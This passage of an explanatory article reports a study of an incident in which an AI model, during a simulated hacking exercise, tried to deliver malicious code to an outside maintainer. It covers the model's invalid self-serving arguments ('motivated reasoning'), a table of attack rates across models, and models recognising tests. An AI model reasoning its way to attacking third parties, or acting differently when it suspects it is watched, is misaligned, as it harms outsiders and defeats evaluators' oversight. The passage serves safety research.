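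Järviniemi and colleagues also considered whether the model had weighed the evidence reasonably but reached the wrong conclusion. They listed 15 kinds of argument that they judged clearly invalid. The model often argued that the maintainer must be simulated because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers keep such files. It also argued that a proper exercise would never direct it to attack an outsider, so the maintainer had to be part of the exercise. This assumes the exercise had directed it to attack the maintainer.

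All the invalid arguments the researchers found supported the conclusion that let the attack go ahead. Random mistakes would sometimes have supported the opposite conclusion. A general lack of ability is also an unlikely cause, because less capable Anthropic models made fewer such arguments. The researchers call the pattern "motivated reasoning".

To find out whether the incident was a one-off, they built 100 other simulated hacking exercises and ran each several times:

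| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% |

The incident was clearly part of a wider pattern, but the lowest rates in the table are too uncertain to establish that Opus 5.5 is safer than Mythos 5.1. Mythos 5.1's 0.3 percent reflects a single occurrence and is compatible with true rates from about 0.01 to 1.8 percent. Opus 5.5's rate of zero in 300 runs rules out true rates above about 1 percent only if the runs were independent, and they came from 100 scenarios run three times each. If the scenario largely determined what the model did, the evidence would be closer to that from 100 independent runs, and the upper limit would be about 3 percent.

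Models that suspect they are being tested may also behave differently. GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89 percent of its runs that its tool results were fabricated, and the researchers left it out of their main analysis of the replays. Newer Anthropic models recognised that the exercise might be a test of their conduct much more often than Mythos 5 did. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't say how much of the improvement comes from better behaviour and how much from better detection of tests. This weakens Holtzman and colleagues' argument, because repeating an experiment is less useful if the subject can tell the repeat from the original situation.

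The cause of the motivated reasoning is also unknown. The researchers suggest that training may have rewarded models for reaching whatever conclusion let them finish a task, whether or not the evidence supported it. They call their evidence for this relatively indirect, because they lacked information about how Anthropic trained the model. They also relied heavily on the models' own chains of thought and answers, though they say they couldn't have understood the incident without these outputs.

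"Motivated reasoning" describes how the model behaves, and could help someone predict the direction of its next mistake. It doesn't identify the calculation that produces the bias or the part of training that created it. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend further investigation, including by researchers with detailed information about the training process.
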